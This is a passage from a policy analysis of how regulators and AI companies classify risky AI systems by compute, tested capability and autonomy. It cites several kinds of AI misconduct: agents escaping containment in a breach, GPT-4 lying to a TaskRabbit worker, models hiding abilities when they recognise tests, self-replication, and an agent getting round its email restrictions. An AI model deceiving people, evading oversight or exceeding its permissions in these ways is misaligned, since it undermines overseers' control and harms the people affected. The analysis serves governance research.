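A finished model can also become more capable if it gets more computing power for each task. An agent might write a longer chain of reasoning, try several solutions or split the work among many copies of itself. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, describes two cases. In the first, extra computing helps only up to the largest amount the model used on a single task during training. In the second, performance keeps improving beyond that amount and reaches levels never seen in training. Tillman thinks the second case is more recent and that developers are still learning to exploit it.

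None of the current thresholds includes this computing, and adding it to the total would not help. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so the test agent uses about 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If it uses 100 million tokens on one very hard problem, that takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than two millionths of its training compute. Letting the agent work a thousand times longer than usual might enable it to solve a problem it would otherwise fail, but would not noticeably change the total.

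A rule on inference would therefore need its own threshold, per task or per customer, and such proposals belong with the duties triggered by events. It would also apply at a different time, because a developer can report a model's training compute once, while inference compute depends on what each user does each day. After a company publishes a model's weights, it can't observe how much compute other people use to run them.

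### Anthropic's disclosure and the dispute over 10^25

Until December 2026, outsiders could only guess how much compute the leading developers used, because most companies keep the figures secret. On 4 December, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. Most of the growth in capabilities had come from algorithmic progress, though Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

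Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, published the same fact that day and said many of the models had used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that he later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. This rules out the explanation that Anthropic had counted only pretraining.

The disclosure is a serious problem for the 10^26 threshold, because California and New York wrote their laws for frontier models and some models at the frontier do not meet the definition. According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, even without limiting the pace of its research. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish thinks reliance on this threshold had already left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation.

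The word "most" in Anthropic's statement leaves room for exceptions. Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26, and his rough guess for the first version of Fable 5 was 3 × 10^26. If that is right, California's law covers Anthropic's strongest public models but misses the tier below. The gap is still substantial, because a slightly weaker model can also break into a computer.

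Anthropic's answer is to lower the threshold. It supported 10^26 FLOP in California as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. A lower threshold would cover more of its models.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported his criticism of a draft bill written by Anthropic that used this figure. He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On 30 November he added that the costs would be harder for small firms to bear than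 for rich ones, which could give the established laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the training compute of leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

Anthropic's disclosure four days later undermines that comparison. If several models near the frontier used less than 10^26 FLOP, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold. The argument about cost still holds, because it depends on which other developers have models above 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's forecast of a hundred or more such models by 2028 suggests that Sacks is right about the direction of the trend. A firm that spends $14 million on a training run has substantial funds, but a team to evaluate the model and write safety reports could add considerably to its costs, while Anthropic already employs such a team.

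Lawmakers could answer much of this objection by combining the lower threshold with a revenue test, as California does for its strictest duties. A small company could then train a model above 10^25 FLOP without taking on the full set of rules. But a small company's model can cause as much damage as a large company's. California may extend more rules to small companies, since *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI companies. Such standards would make the level of the compute threshold less important.

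A lower threshold also won't stay suitable for long. At a sixfold yearly improvement in training efficiency, a capability that needed 6 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 would need 10^25 a year later. Anthropic's proposal would therefore give regulators about a year before the same problem returned. That may be worth having, but McCandlish also argues that regulators should consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, not only the size of a single training run.

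### Compute and propensity

All three risks require some ability, so a low compute count is slightly reassuring. A model trained with 10^21 FLOP is unlikely to break out of a test environment. But models below the legal thresholds have already carried out at least the simplest form of self-replication. Pan and colleagues' agents, which copied themselves when told to, ran on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The models' developers report about 15 trillion and 18 trillion training tokens, so the formula gives roughly 6 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP, both below 10^25.

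Training compute gives no direct information about how a model tends to behave. The 6ND formula includes the number of training tokens but not their content, and reinforcement learning takes as many operations to reward bad behavior as good behavior. A developer could train one agent to ask before it deletes anything and another to finish its task whatever the consequences, and report the same training compute for both. The two models in the Hugging Face breach were similar in scale, but most of the activity came from the one that OpenAI had trained to be persistent.

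A small amount of further training can also change a model's behaviour. Training the test agent's model on 100 million tokens of examples in which it ignores its safeguards takes about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP. This barely changes the model's total training compute, and it is about 70,000 times less than the EU's one-third test requires for whoever does the training to become the provider of a new model.

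Anthropic's own results suggest that more pretraining can accompany better behaviour. 机器之心 reports scores from an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, for four models that went through later training at about the same time. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. Under a compute threshold, the model with the best score would receive the most attention.

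Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, with good reason. Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of recognising that it was in a test, so it may behave worse outside tests. Four models from one company can't establish a general rule, and a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. But Kaplan's explanation is plausible. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them assigns rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score. The harm then depends on which behaviour the mistake rewards, and this can't be determined from the number of operations used in training.

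### The test agent between the thresholds

With 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the test agent's model is above both EU thresholds and below all the others:

| Where | Class | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU | General-purpose model, presumed to have systemic risk | The developer must notify the Commission and take on the strictest duties for models |
| California and New York | Not a frontier model | No duties for this model under either law |
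| South Korea | Below the limit for safety measures | Only duties that don't depend on compute, such as telling users that they are dealing with generative AI |

In the EU, the developer could try the Article 52 rebuttal, but its case would be weak because a model that writes code, runs commands and can rent computers is nearly the opposite of a harmless special-purpose model. The resulting duties are more relevant than those for high-risk systems, because the EU's Code of Practice for model providers lists loss of control and offensive hacking among the risks providers must assess.

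In California, New York and South Korea, the developer could train the same model on another 33 trillion tokens, more than doubling its training data, before reaching the threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

The agent's training compute, and therefore its class, is the same at all three stages of its history. The disagreement over internal use described earlier still affects when most of the EU duties begin, but a developer that plans to sell the model must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that training will cross the threshold. The main advantage of compute over delivery mode is that the Commission can learn about the model before any customer does.

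## Classification by measured capability

Classification by measured capability assigns a model to a class according to how well it does on tasks that resemble something dangerous. Testers can use such tasks to try to find out directly whether the test agent could steal its own weights, which a developer can't learn by counting the operations used to train the agent's model. A rule based on measured capability can also refer to self-proliferation by name, which rules based on delivery mode, purpose or compute do not.

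### From a dangerous ability to a class

To set a capability class, someone names a dangerous ability, chooses tests for it, decides which score counts as having it, and attaches safeguards to that score.

Anthropic published an early example in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. One of the abilities it named was autonomous replication. The tests for it were a short list of tasks, such as writing a worm that runs on a language model. A model that reached a 50% success rate across the list needed stronger security and stricter checks before release. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, says the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

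Each step requires judgement. Writing a worm is only a stand-in for replication, and a model might do it well but fail to pay for a server. The 50% cutoff is also arbitrary, since an agent that succeeds on 30% of tries may be just as dangerous if it can keep trying. The company also has to guess how soon a model will reach the threshold, because the safeguards have to be ready before then.

### Designation by the European Commission

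Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

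Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria the Commission must consider, which include the model's number of parameters, training data, training compute, and types of input and output. They also include benchmark results, such as how many tasks the model can do without further training, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. Another criterion is reach, and the Act presumes a high market impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

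Suppose the test agent's developer distils its model into a smaller one that codes almost as well but took only 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The compute presumption would not apply, but the Commission could still designate the small model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this power is meant to cover models whose impact matches that of the most advanced ones. The provider could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons.

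The route is flexible, but neither Article 51 nor the annex sets a test score that determines whether a model qualifies. The comparison with the most advanced models is about general capability, so a mediocre model that was very good at copying itself might not qualify. The standard also rises as the most advanced models improve, even though a model that could break into a hospital's network last year can still do so this year.

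### What the Code of Practice asks providers to test

Inside the systemic-risk class, the tests become more specific. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that providers must always assess under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- loss of control;
- offensive hacking;
- harmful manipulation.

The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists self-replication, deception and evasion of human oversight among the possible causes. Providers must consider a model's propensities and its access to tools as well as its abilities, so they must examine all three of the risks used here. Of the legal texts covered so far, the Code comes closest to addressing these risks.

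But the Code leaves the thresholds to the providers. Each provider defines its own risk tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and decides which tier is acceptable with which safeguards. Two providers could therefore run the same replication test, get the same score and reach different conclusions. Both would have to explain their reasoning to the Commission, which can disagree.

The Code also does little to cover small harms. Systemic risks are large in scale by definition, so an agent that deletes one customer's backup would matter mainly as a sign that more serious harm is possible.

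### Companies' thresholds for AI research and replication

The leading developers publish their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in the version of September 2025, cover similar ground:

| Company | Threshold for AI research | Threshold for autonomous replication |
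|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, probably because of automation | None |
| OpenAI | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": fully automated AI research, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | None; OpenAI lists replication as an area for further research |
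| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated progress, for example to double the 2020–2024 rate, or can automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams | None |

The empty column is surprising because replication was once a standard entry. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, had a level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain additional copies of itself on rented hardware. The company dropped this level, which almost exactly described self-proliferation, in the next version. Anthropic replaced its replication threshold in October 2024 with a checkpoint for general autonomy. Its current policy has four thresholds, none for replication. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

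The change is defensible because a copy on a rented server does little damage if it can't hide, earn money or attack anything, and a model that can do those things will probably also reach a threshold for hacking or research. This argument is weaker for open weights, since many people could start such copies and nobody could recall them all. Once a company drops a named threshold, outsiders also lose a simple question to ask about each new model.

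Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI partly overlaps with this. It applies to systems that an organisation relies on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. They must also plausibly be able to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. An agent that stole its own weights and escaped might well meet that description, but the Medicare breach and Kiro's outage would not.

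Two of the three conditions, reliance and access, describe how people use a system, so Anthropic's table uses the term "capability or usage threshold". The same model could be below the threshold in a call centre and above it in Anthropic's own research group.

Companies can also revise these definitions whenever they like. Anthropic's July 2026 policy is the ninth version in under three years and the fifth since February.

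### OECD indicators and "precursor" traits

In June 2025 the OECD introduced a broader scale, the AI Capability Indicators, which rates AI on nine human abilities, including language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity and handling objects. Each ability has five levels, and the fifth corresponds to full human ability. The first ratings placed AI at level 2 or 3 on most abilities, but they describe AI at around the end of 2024 and are now badly out of date.

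The indicators help governments think about schools and jobs. They have no level for replication and no duties attached to any level. A rating for "problem solving" also averages over many problems, while a break-in requires skill at only a few. A regulator could use the indicators to decide which models should get specialised tests, but not to replace those tests.

At the other extreme, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban AI systems based on their capabilities. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the US bill in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Banning precursors makes sense if superintelligence is too dangerous to test, because the law then has to stop developers before they build it.

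Wording a trait is much harder when the consequence is a ban, because a mistake could make an ordinary product illegal. A company that misjudges its own threshold may add safeguards too early. Reason magazine made a similar objection to a ban in November 2026 under the headline "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI". For example, a hypothetical ban on any system "able to copy itself" would have covered the two downloadable models that Pan and colleagues tested in 2024. Adding "without authorisation and against active defences" would exclude them, but someone would have to build the defences and run the test.

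### A failed test proves little

An agent that passes a replication test has shown that it can do the task under those conditions. Failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may lack the ability or the testers may have given it a poor prompt, too little time or the wrong tools. A test result is therefore a lower bound on ability, and how far it falls below the agent's actual ability depends partly on how hard the testers tried.

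Tests also stop being informative once they saturate, meaning that models score near the top. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, this has happened to the company's best task-based tests for automated research. These tests can no longer show how far above the threshold a model is, or how much better the next one will be.

A model that recognises a test may behave unusually well, or fail on purpose to hide an ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. It adds that abilities and propensities could change suddenly as models grow.

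Some of these problems affect capability tests less than tests of behaviour. A model that seeks high scores, whether or not developers trained it to, will tend to show what it can do. Testers can also fine-tune the model on the task, which makes an ability harder to hide. They can't measure propensity this way, because a model trained to attack someone may do so only because of that training.

### Rare behaviour and short tests

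Suppose an agent breaks into someone else's server once in every 100,000 tasks, when something blocks its work. Testers who watch 1,000 realistic tasks have only about a 1% chance of seeing it happen:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.01

If an agent breaks into a computer system unprompted once in every 100,000 tasks, customers who give it ten million tasks should expect about 100 break-ins. Capability tests could correctly show that the agent is a skilled hacker without showing how often it would hack unprompted. Testers are more likely to see a break-in if they choose situations that make hacking more likely, but they have to guess which situations those are, and the rate they measure no longer applies to ordinary work.

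Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether more capable AI systems would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether the models have simply learned in training to do well on them.

Classifying systems by capability can be useful even without good measures of propensity. If a model can't copy its weights outside the developer's systems, its propensity to do so hardly matters. Much of today's confidence in AI safety rests on this reasoning, which stops applying as models become more capable.

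### Tools and other models fill the gaps

An agent can get others to do what it can't do itself. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 describes a test in which the model could not solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. With some help from researchers, it asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it was a person with impaired vision. A test of image recognition would have recorded a failure, but the model got past the CAPTCHA by deceiving the worker.

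A model can also do more with the help of other models. One agent may find a flaw in a server and leave a note for another that is better at exploiting it, as OpenAI's agents did in the package service. Testers who examine each model alone may find that neither can complete the attack. They cannot test every combination, because a deployer can connect a model to thousands of tools and to models built after the test.

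The result of a capability test therefore applies only to a model with a particular set of tools on a particular date. Laws that use such tests need to specify which changes require a new test. Connecting the model to a bank account is an obvious candidate, but most updates are smaller.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic during 2026 show how far one can rely on these measurements. In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October.

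The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

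The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Their criticism of the methods seems more reliable than their estimate of the risk, because they could find weak arguments by reading the report, but the risk depends on facts outside it.

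Earlier reviews had raised similar doubts. In March, METR (2026) warned that the evidence about a model's alignment was weakened because the model recognized when it was being tested. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low.

A conclusion that depends on AI systems having limited ability will soon be out of date, and how soon depends on how fast their ability is growing. METR examined that growth rate next.

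### A threshold met on expectation

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Anthropic gave METR much more access than before, including data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

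Anthropic's threshold for automated research is also a doubling. The policy gives an example in which a combination of more computing and better algorithms normally produces a ninefold "effective scale-up" each year. If the normal yearly factor is g, doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years into one, which gives

g² = 9² = 81

In the same example, 1.3 times the normal rate would mean about a 17-fold scale-up, and three times the rate would mean a 729-fold one. METR's range therefore extends from well below the threshold to far above it. A training-compute count is much more precise, even with the 30% margin of error that the EU allows.

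The answer also depends on which models the evaluator can see. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos. Adding recent internal models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A regulator who tested only released products would have measured a slower trend than the company was experiencing.

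METR agreed in its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, also thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because a doubling counts if the company either observes or expects it.

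A forecast makes sense if the aim is to prepare before a model arrives, since strong protection against theft can take years to build. But a forecast is easier to adjust than a test score, and outsiders can't rerun it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that its release could accelerate other developers. The public therefore knows that the company has crossed its own threshold, but has seen little of the evidence that determined when it did.

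The consequences are milder than under the original policy. Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report covers a model above this threshold and the public version has significant redactions. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems. It recommends that the industry adopt security that could withstand well-resourced attackers, but says it can't commit to following all of its industry-wide recommendations alone.

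Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised the February rewrite of the policy for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Both have a point about competition, since a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But after the change, this capability threshold leads mostly to more scrutiny and planning. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, had proposed the stronger rule that companies pause at the early warning signs unless they have already put protective measures in place.

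### Margins, outside evaluators and repeated tests

Defenders of capability thresholds know that tests are imperfect, and one of their practical answers is a safety margin. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must allow for errors in their tests and for later improvements when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let a model keep the ordinary safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold.

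When progress speeds up, models cross a given margin sooner. The 2025 policy called for a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months' worth of other improvements. A fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months if effective compute grows ninefold a year, and less than four months if it grows 81-fold. At the faster rate, a company must either test twice as often to keep the same capability margin, or widen the margin and apply costly safeguards to models that don't need them yet.

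Outside evaluators address another weakness, which is that companies assess their own systems. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team of six from METR access to internal tools and systems nearly equal to that of its own risk assessors. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the company gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analyses. This is a real improvement on the terms of the October review, but METR still depends on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic can still redact confidential information.

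Cotra supports such roles for outsiders but worries that talk of auditing and verification is ahead of the science, because companies don't yet make standard claims that anyone could verify. This objection is strong for propensity but less convincing for replication, since an evaluator can check whether a copy is running on another machine.

Repeating the tests helps account for changes in models and tools. METR (2026) argued in a June progress report that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising for misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. METR had piloted this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined agents that the companies used internally. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months. If the pace of progress has doubled, six months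 now brings as much change as a year did before.

Classification by measured capability doesn't work well for models with published weights. The developer can test the model thoroughly before publication, but it can't retest every version that other people later train, or retest the model with every set of tools they attach.

### A test agent that passes some replication tests

Suppose the test agent's developer runs tests for the four steps of self-proliferation. The agent rents computing successfully in 90% of attempts, which is unsurprising because that is one of its functions. It gets its weights out of the company's protected storage in 5%. Given the weights, it installs and starts a working copy in 95%, and it keeps the copy running for a month in 60%. These results would place it as follows:

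| Scheme | Class | Effect of the replication tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Systemic risk, already presumed from training compute | They help to determine the risk tier and the safeguards, both of which the developer defines |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | No class for replication | They could count towards the threshold for misaligned AI if a company relied on the agent for sensitive work |
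| OpenAI's 2025 framework | No class for replication | They would inform research only |
| Google DeepMind's 2024 framework | Close to the level for autonomy | The agent can run and sustain copies on hardware it rents, once it has the weights |
| OECD indicators | Ratings on general abilities | None |

While only employees use the agent, and later while customers use it online, the agent has to complete all four steps. If the steps are independent and it gets one try at each, its chance of success is

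0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 2.6%

A developer could reasonably put the agent in a low class on that evidence, provided it also watched for repeated attempts. When it publishes the weights, the hardest step disappears. An agent that someone has equipped with tools for running commands and renting computers needs only the other three, and its chance rises to

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 51%

The model's capabilities are the same in both calculations. A developer that plans to publish the weights should therefore run the replication tests as if the agent already had the weights.

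## Classification by degree of autonomy

Classification by degree of autonomy sorts AI systems by how much they do without human approval. The same agent, with the same model and skills, can ask permission before every command or run overnight unsupervised. A person can catch a mistake before it does damage only in the first case.

Two influential definitions of AI systems already mention autonomy. The OECD describes AI systems that "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment", and the EU AI Act covers systems designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of eleven legal and policy frameworks, found similar wording in American guidance. But neither definition defines the levels or attaches a duty to any of them. The phrase only makes the definitions broader, so that a chatbot that waits for each question and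 an agent that runs for a week both count as AI systems.

### Scales based on the user's role

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for controlling undersea equipment remotely, and the car industry has six levels of driving automation. For its own levels, the framework adopts a scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement:

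| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, while the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

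Feng and colleagues' running example is an agent asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user looks for sources and the agent suggests search terms, while at level 5 the agent delivers a finished report. The model and tools are the same at every level, so they treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability.

They propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit a working agent and evidence that it can't operate above that level, and the body would run its own tests. Giving the agent new tools or moving it to a new environment would require a new certificate.

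In these tests, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it fails too often, a person gives it more help in each round until it succeeds, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. An agent that often fails and never asks for permission would need a lot of help to pass, so it could get a low level even though nobody checks its actions in ordinary use.

The numbering can also confuse readers. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scale, by Feng and colleagues, with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues. In the earlier scale, the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. In the scale of Feng and colleagues, the user is the collaborator at level 2 and the consultant at level 3. If a law referred only to "level 3", companies would not know which scale it meant.

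Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Infocomm Media Development Authority for organisations that deploy agents, sets out four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a person approves every action. At the highest, the agent works without approval and a person may audit it afterwards. The deploying organisation assesses each use itself. It also considers how detailed the agent's instructions are, since an agent that follows a fixed procedure has fewer choices to make.

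Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade autonomy from 0 to 5, but treat it as one of four dimensions. The others are efficacy (how much the agent can change and how important its environment is), the complexity of the agent's goals, and the range of tasks it can do. Of the four products they scored, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both got 3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo got 1 for efficacy, because its moves affect only the game, while Claude got 3.

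The efficacy scale doesn't fit coding agents well. It distinguishes simulated environments, "mediated" ones in which a person carries out what the AI suggests, and physical ones. A coding agent can cause real data loss by deleting a live database, without a person carrying out the command or any physical object moving.

### Shanghai's grades for business use

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association's *Artificial intelligence—Agent capability grading and evaluation method* (2026), a draft standard, grades how well an agent supports professional work. An L1 agent starts only when a person activates it and follows single instructions or a preset workflow. An L2 agent completes routine tasks within fixed procedures, and an L3 agent turns a vague request into a finished result on its own. An L4 agent sets task goals, coordinates people and other agents, and improves itself by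 reviewing its past work.

Customers, developers or outside evaluators can run the tests, preferably in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no harm. They should write at least ten test items for each requirement. The score is the percentage of available points that the agent earns, and it must exceed a pass mark of at least 80. Testers deduct points for harmful operations such as maliciously deleting data. An agent that loses points this way could still pass unless testers fail it outright, which they can do if its conduct is illegal.

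The requirements for the Shanghai grades include a task success rate of at least 85% at L2, 95% at L3 and 99% at L4. A high grade is therefore a mark of quality, and companies will want to advertise it. If a law imposed heavier duties on highly autonomous systems, the same companies would want the lowest grade they could defend. A regulator that adopted these grades would have to expect agents to underperform in tests that developers now want them to pass.

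### A setting that users can change

An agent's developer often can't state before sale how much freedom each customer will give it, whereas a catheter's maker can state how long the catheter should stay in the body. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that an employee of a leading AI company recommended permission menus with the options "Allow once, Always allow, Always Deny". A user who is tired of approving commands can choose "Always allow", which immediately raises the agent's level of autonomy.

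Certifying a system at its maximum level of autonomy partly solves this problem, because the developer knows what that level is. But any agent with an unattended mode would then be in the top class, even for customers who never turn the mode on. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) proposes reassessing systems after major updates or about a year of use, which would be much too slow to keep up with a setting that users can change from a menu.

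A setting may also constrain an agent less than it appears to. In a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends enforcing approvals through the surrounding system where possible, because an agent can bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. An agent whose prompt tells it to ask first is less constrained than one whose software blocks each command until a person approves it, though both might be sold as "human-approved".

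### Permissions and actions that can't be undone

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from the ability to act. Their example is an agent that can run all day without supervision but do very little harm, because it can use only a calculator. IMDA similarly distinguishes autonomy from "action-space", the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow. IMDA also considers in its guidance whether the agent can change data or only read it, and whether its changes are reversible. For example, a user can easily move a wrongly scheduled meeting but can't unsend an email to a customer.

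Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, took this approach with its own IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. An AI agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer's approval, although the person who made the request confirms the result. For another 30%, the agent finds the likely cause and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

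The Dayos agent's level of autonomy therefore varies with the request. Classifying it by request is more useful than assigning one level to the whole product. IMDA's account shows that this method is practical, but it gives no error rates, so it does not show that the method prevents harm.

Permissions are also hard to list completely. Mohanty describes an agent that has no access to email but discovers that it can send a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Someone who read only its list of tools would conclude that it couldn't do this. The agents that broke into Hugging Face went further and escaped the environment that was supposed to contain them. Permissions are a better guide to potential harm than the level of autonomy, but only if the controls that enforce them work.

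### Longer tasks at the same level

Two agents can have the same level and permissions but very different chances of making a mistake, because one has more steps to complete. If an agent has a 1% chance of an error at each step and the steps are independent, its chance of at least one error in 100 steps is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, the probability of at least one error is about 10% for a ten-step task and over 99% for a 500-step task. An industry leader interviewed by Mohanty described the risk as "the probability of error multiplied by the number of steps in the chain". That product is the expected number of errors, which is one for a 100-step task. It is close to the probability of at least one error for short tasks but overstates it for long ones.

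To reduce the chance of any error in 100 steps to 5%, a developer would have to cut the error rate to about one in 2,000 steps, if errors were independent and never corrected. In practice, a coding agent that tests its work can correct many of its own mistakes, while an early misunderstanding can make every later step wrong.

Most errors are also harmless. Suppose that only five of the 100 steps are irreversible. The chance of an error in at least one of those five is about 5%, and a person who reviews only those steps makes five decisions instead of 100. This is a good argument for IMDA's advice, in the January version of its framework, to require approval before irreversible actions such as making payments or permanently deleting data.

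### Approval by someone who has been misled

A person's approval helps only if that person understands what will happen. Suppose an agent asks, "Delete temporary files to free disk space?" and the files include a customer's only backup. The user agrees, the backup is deleted, and the log records that a human approved the deletion. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, the user was an approver, as the design intended, even though they didn't know the backup would be deleted.

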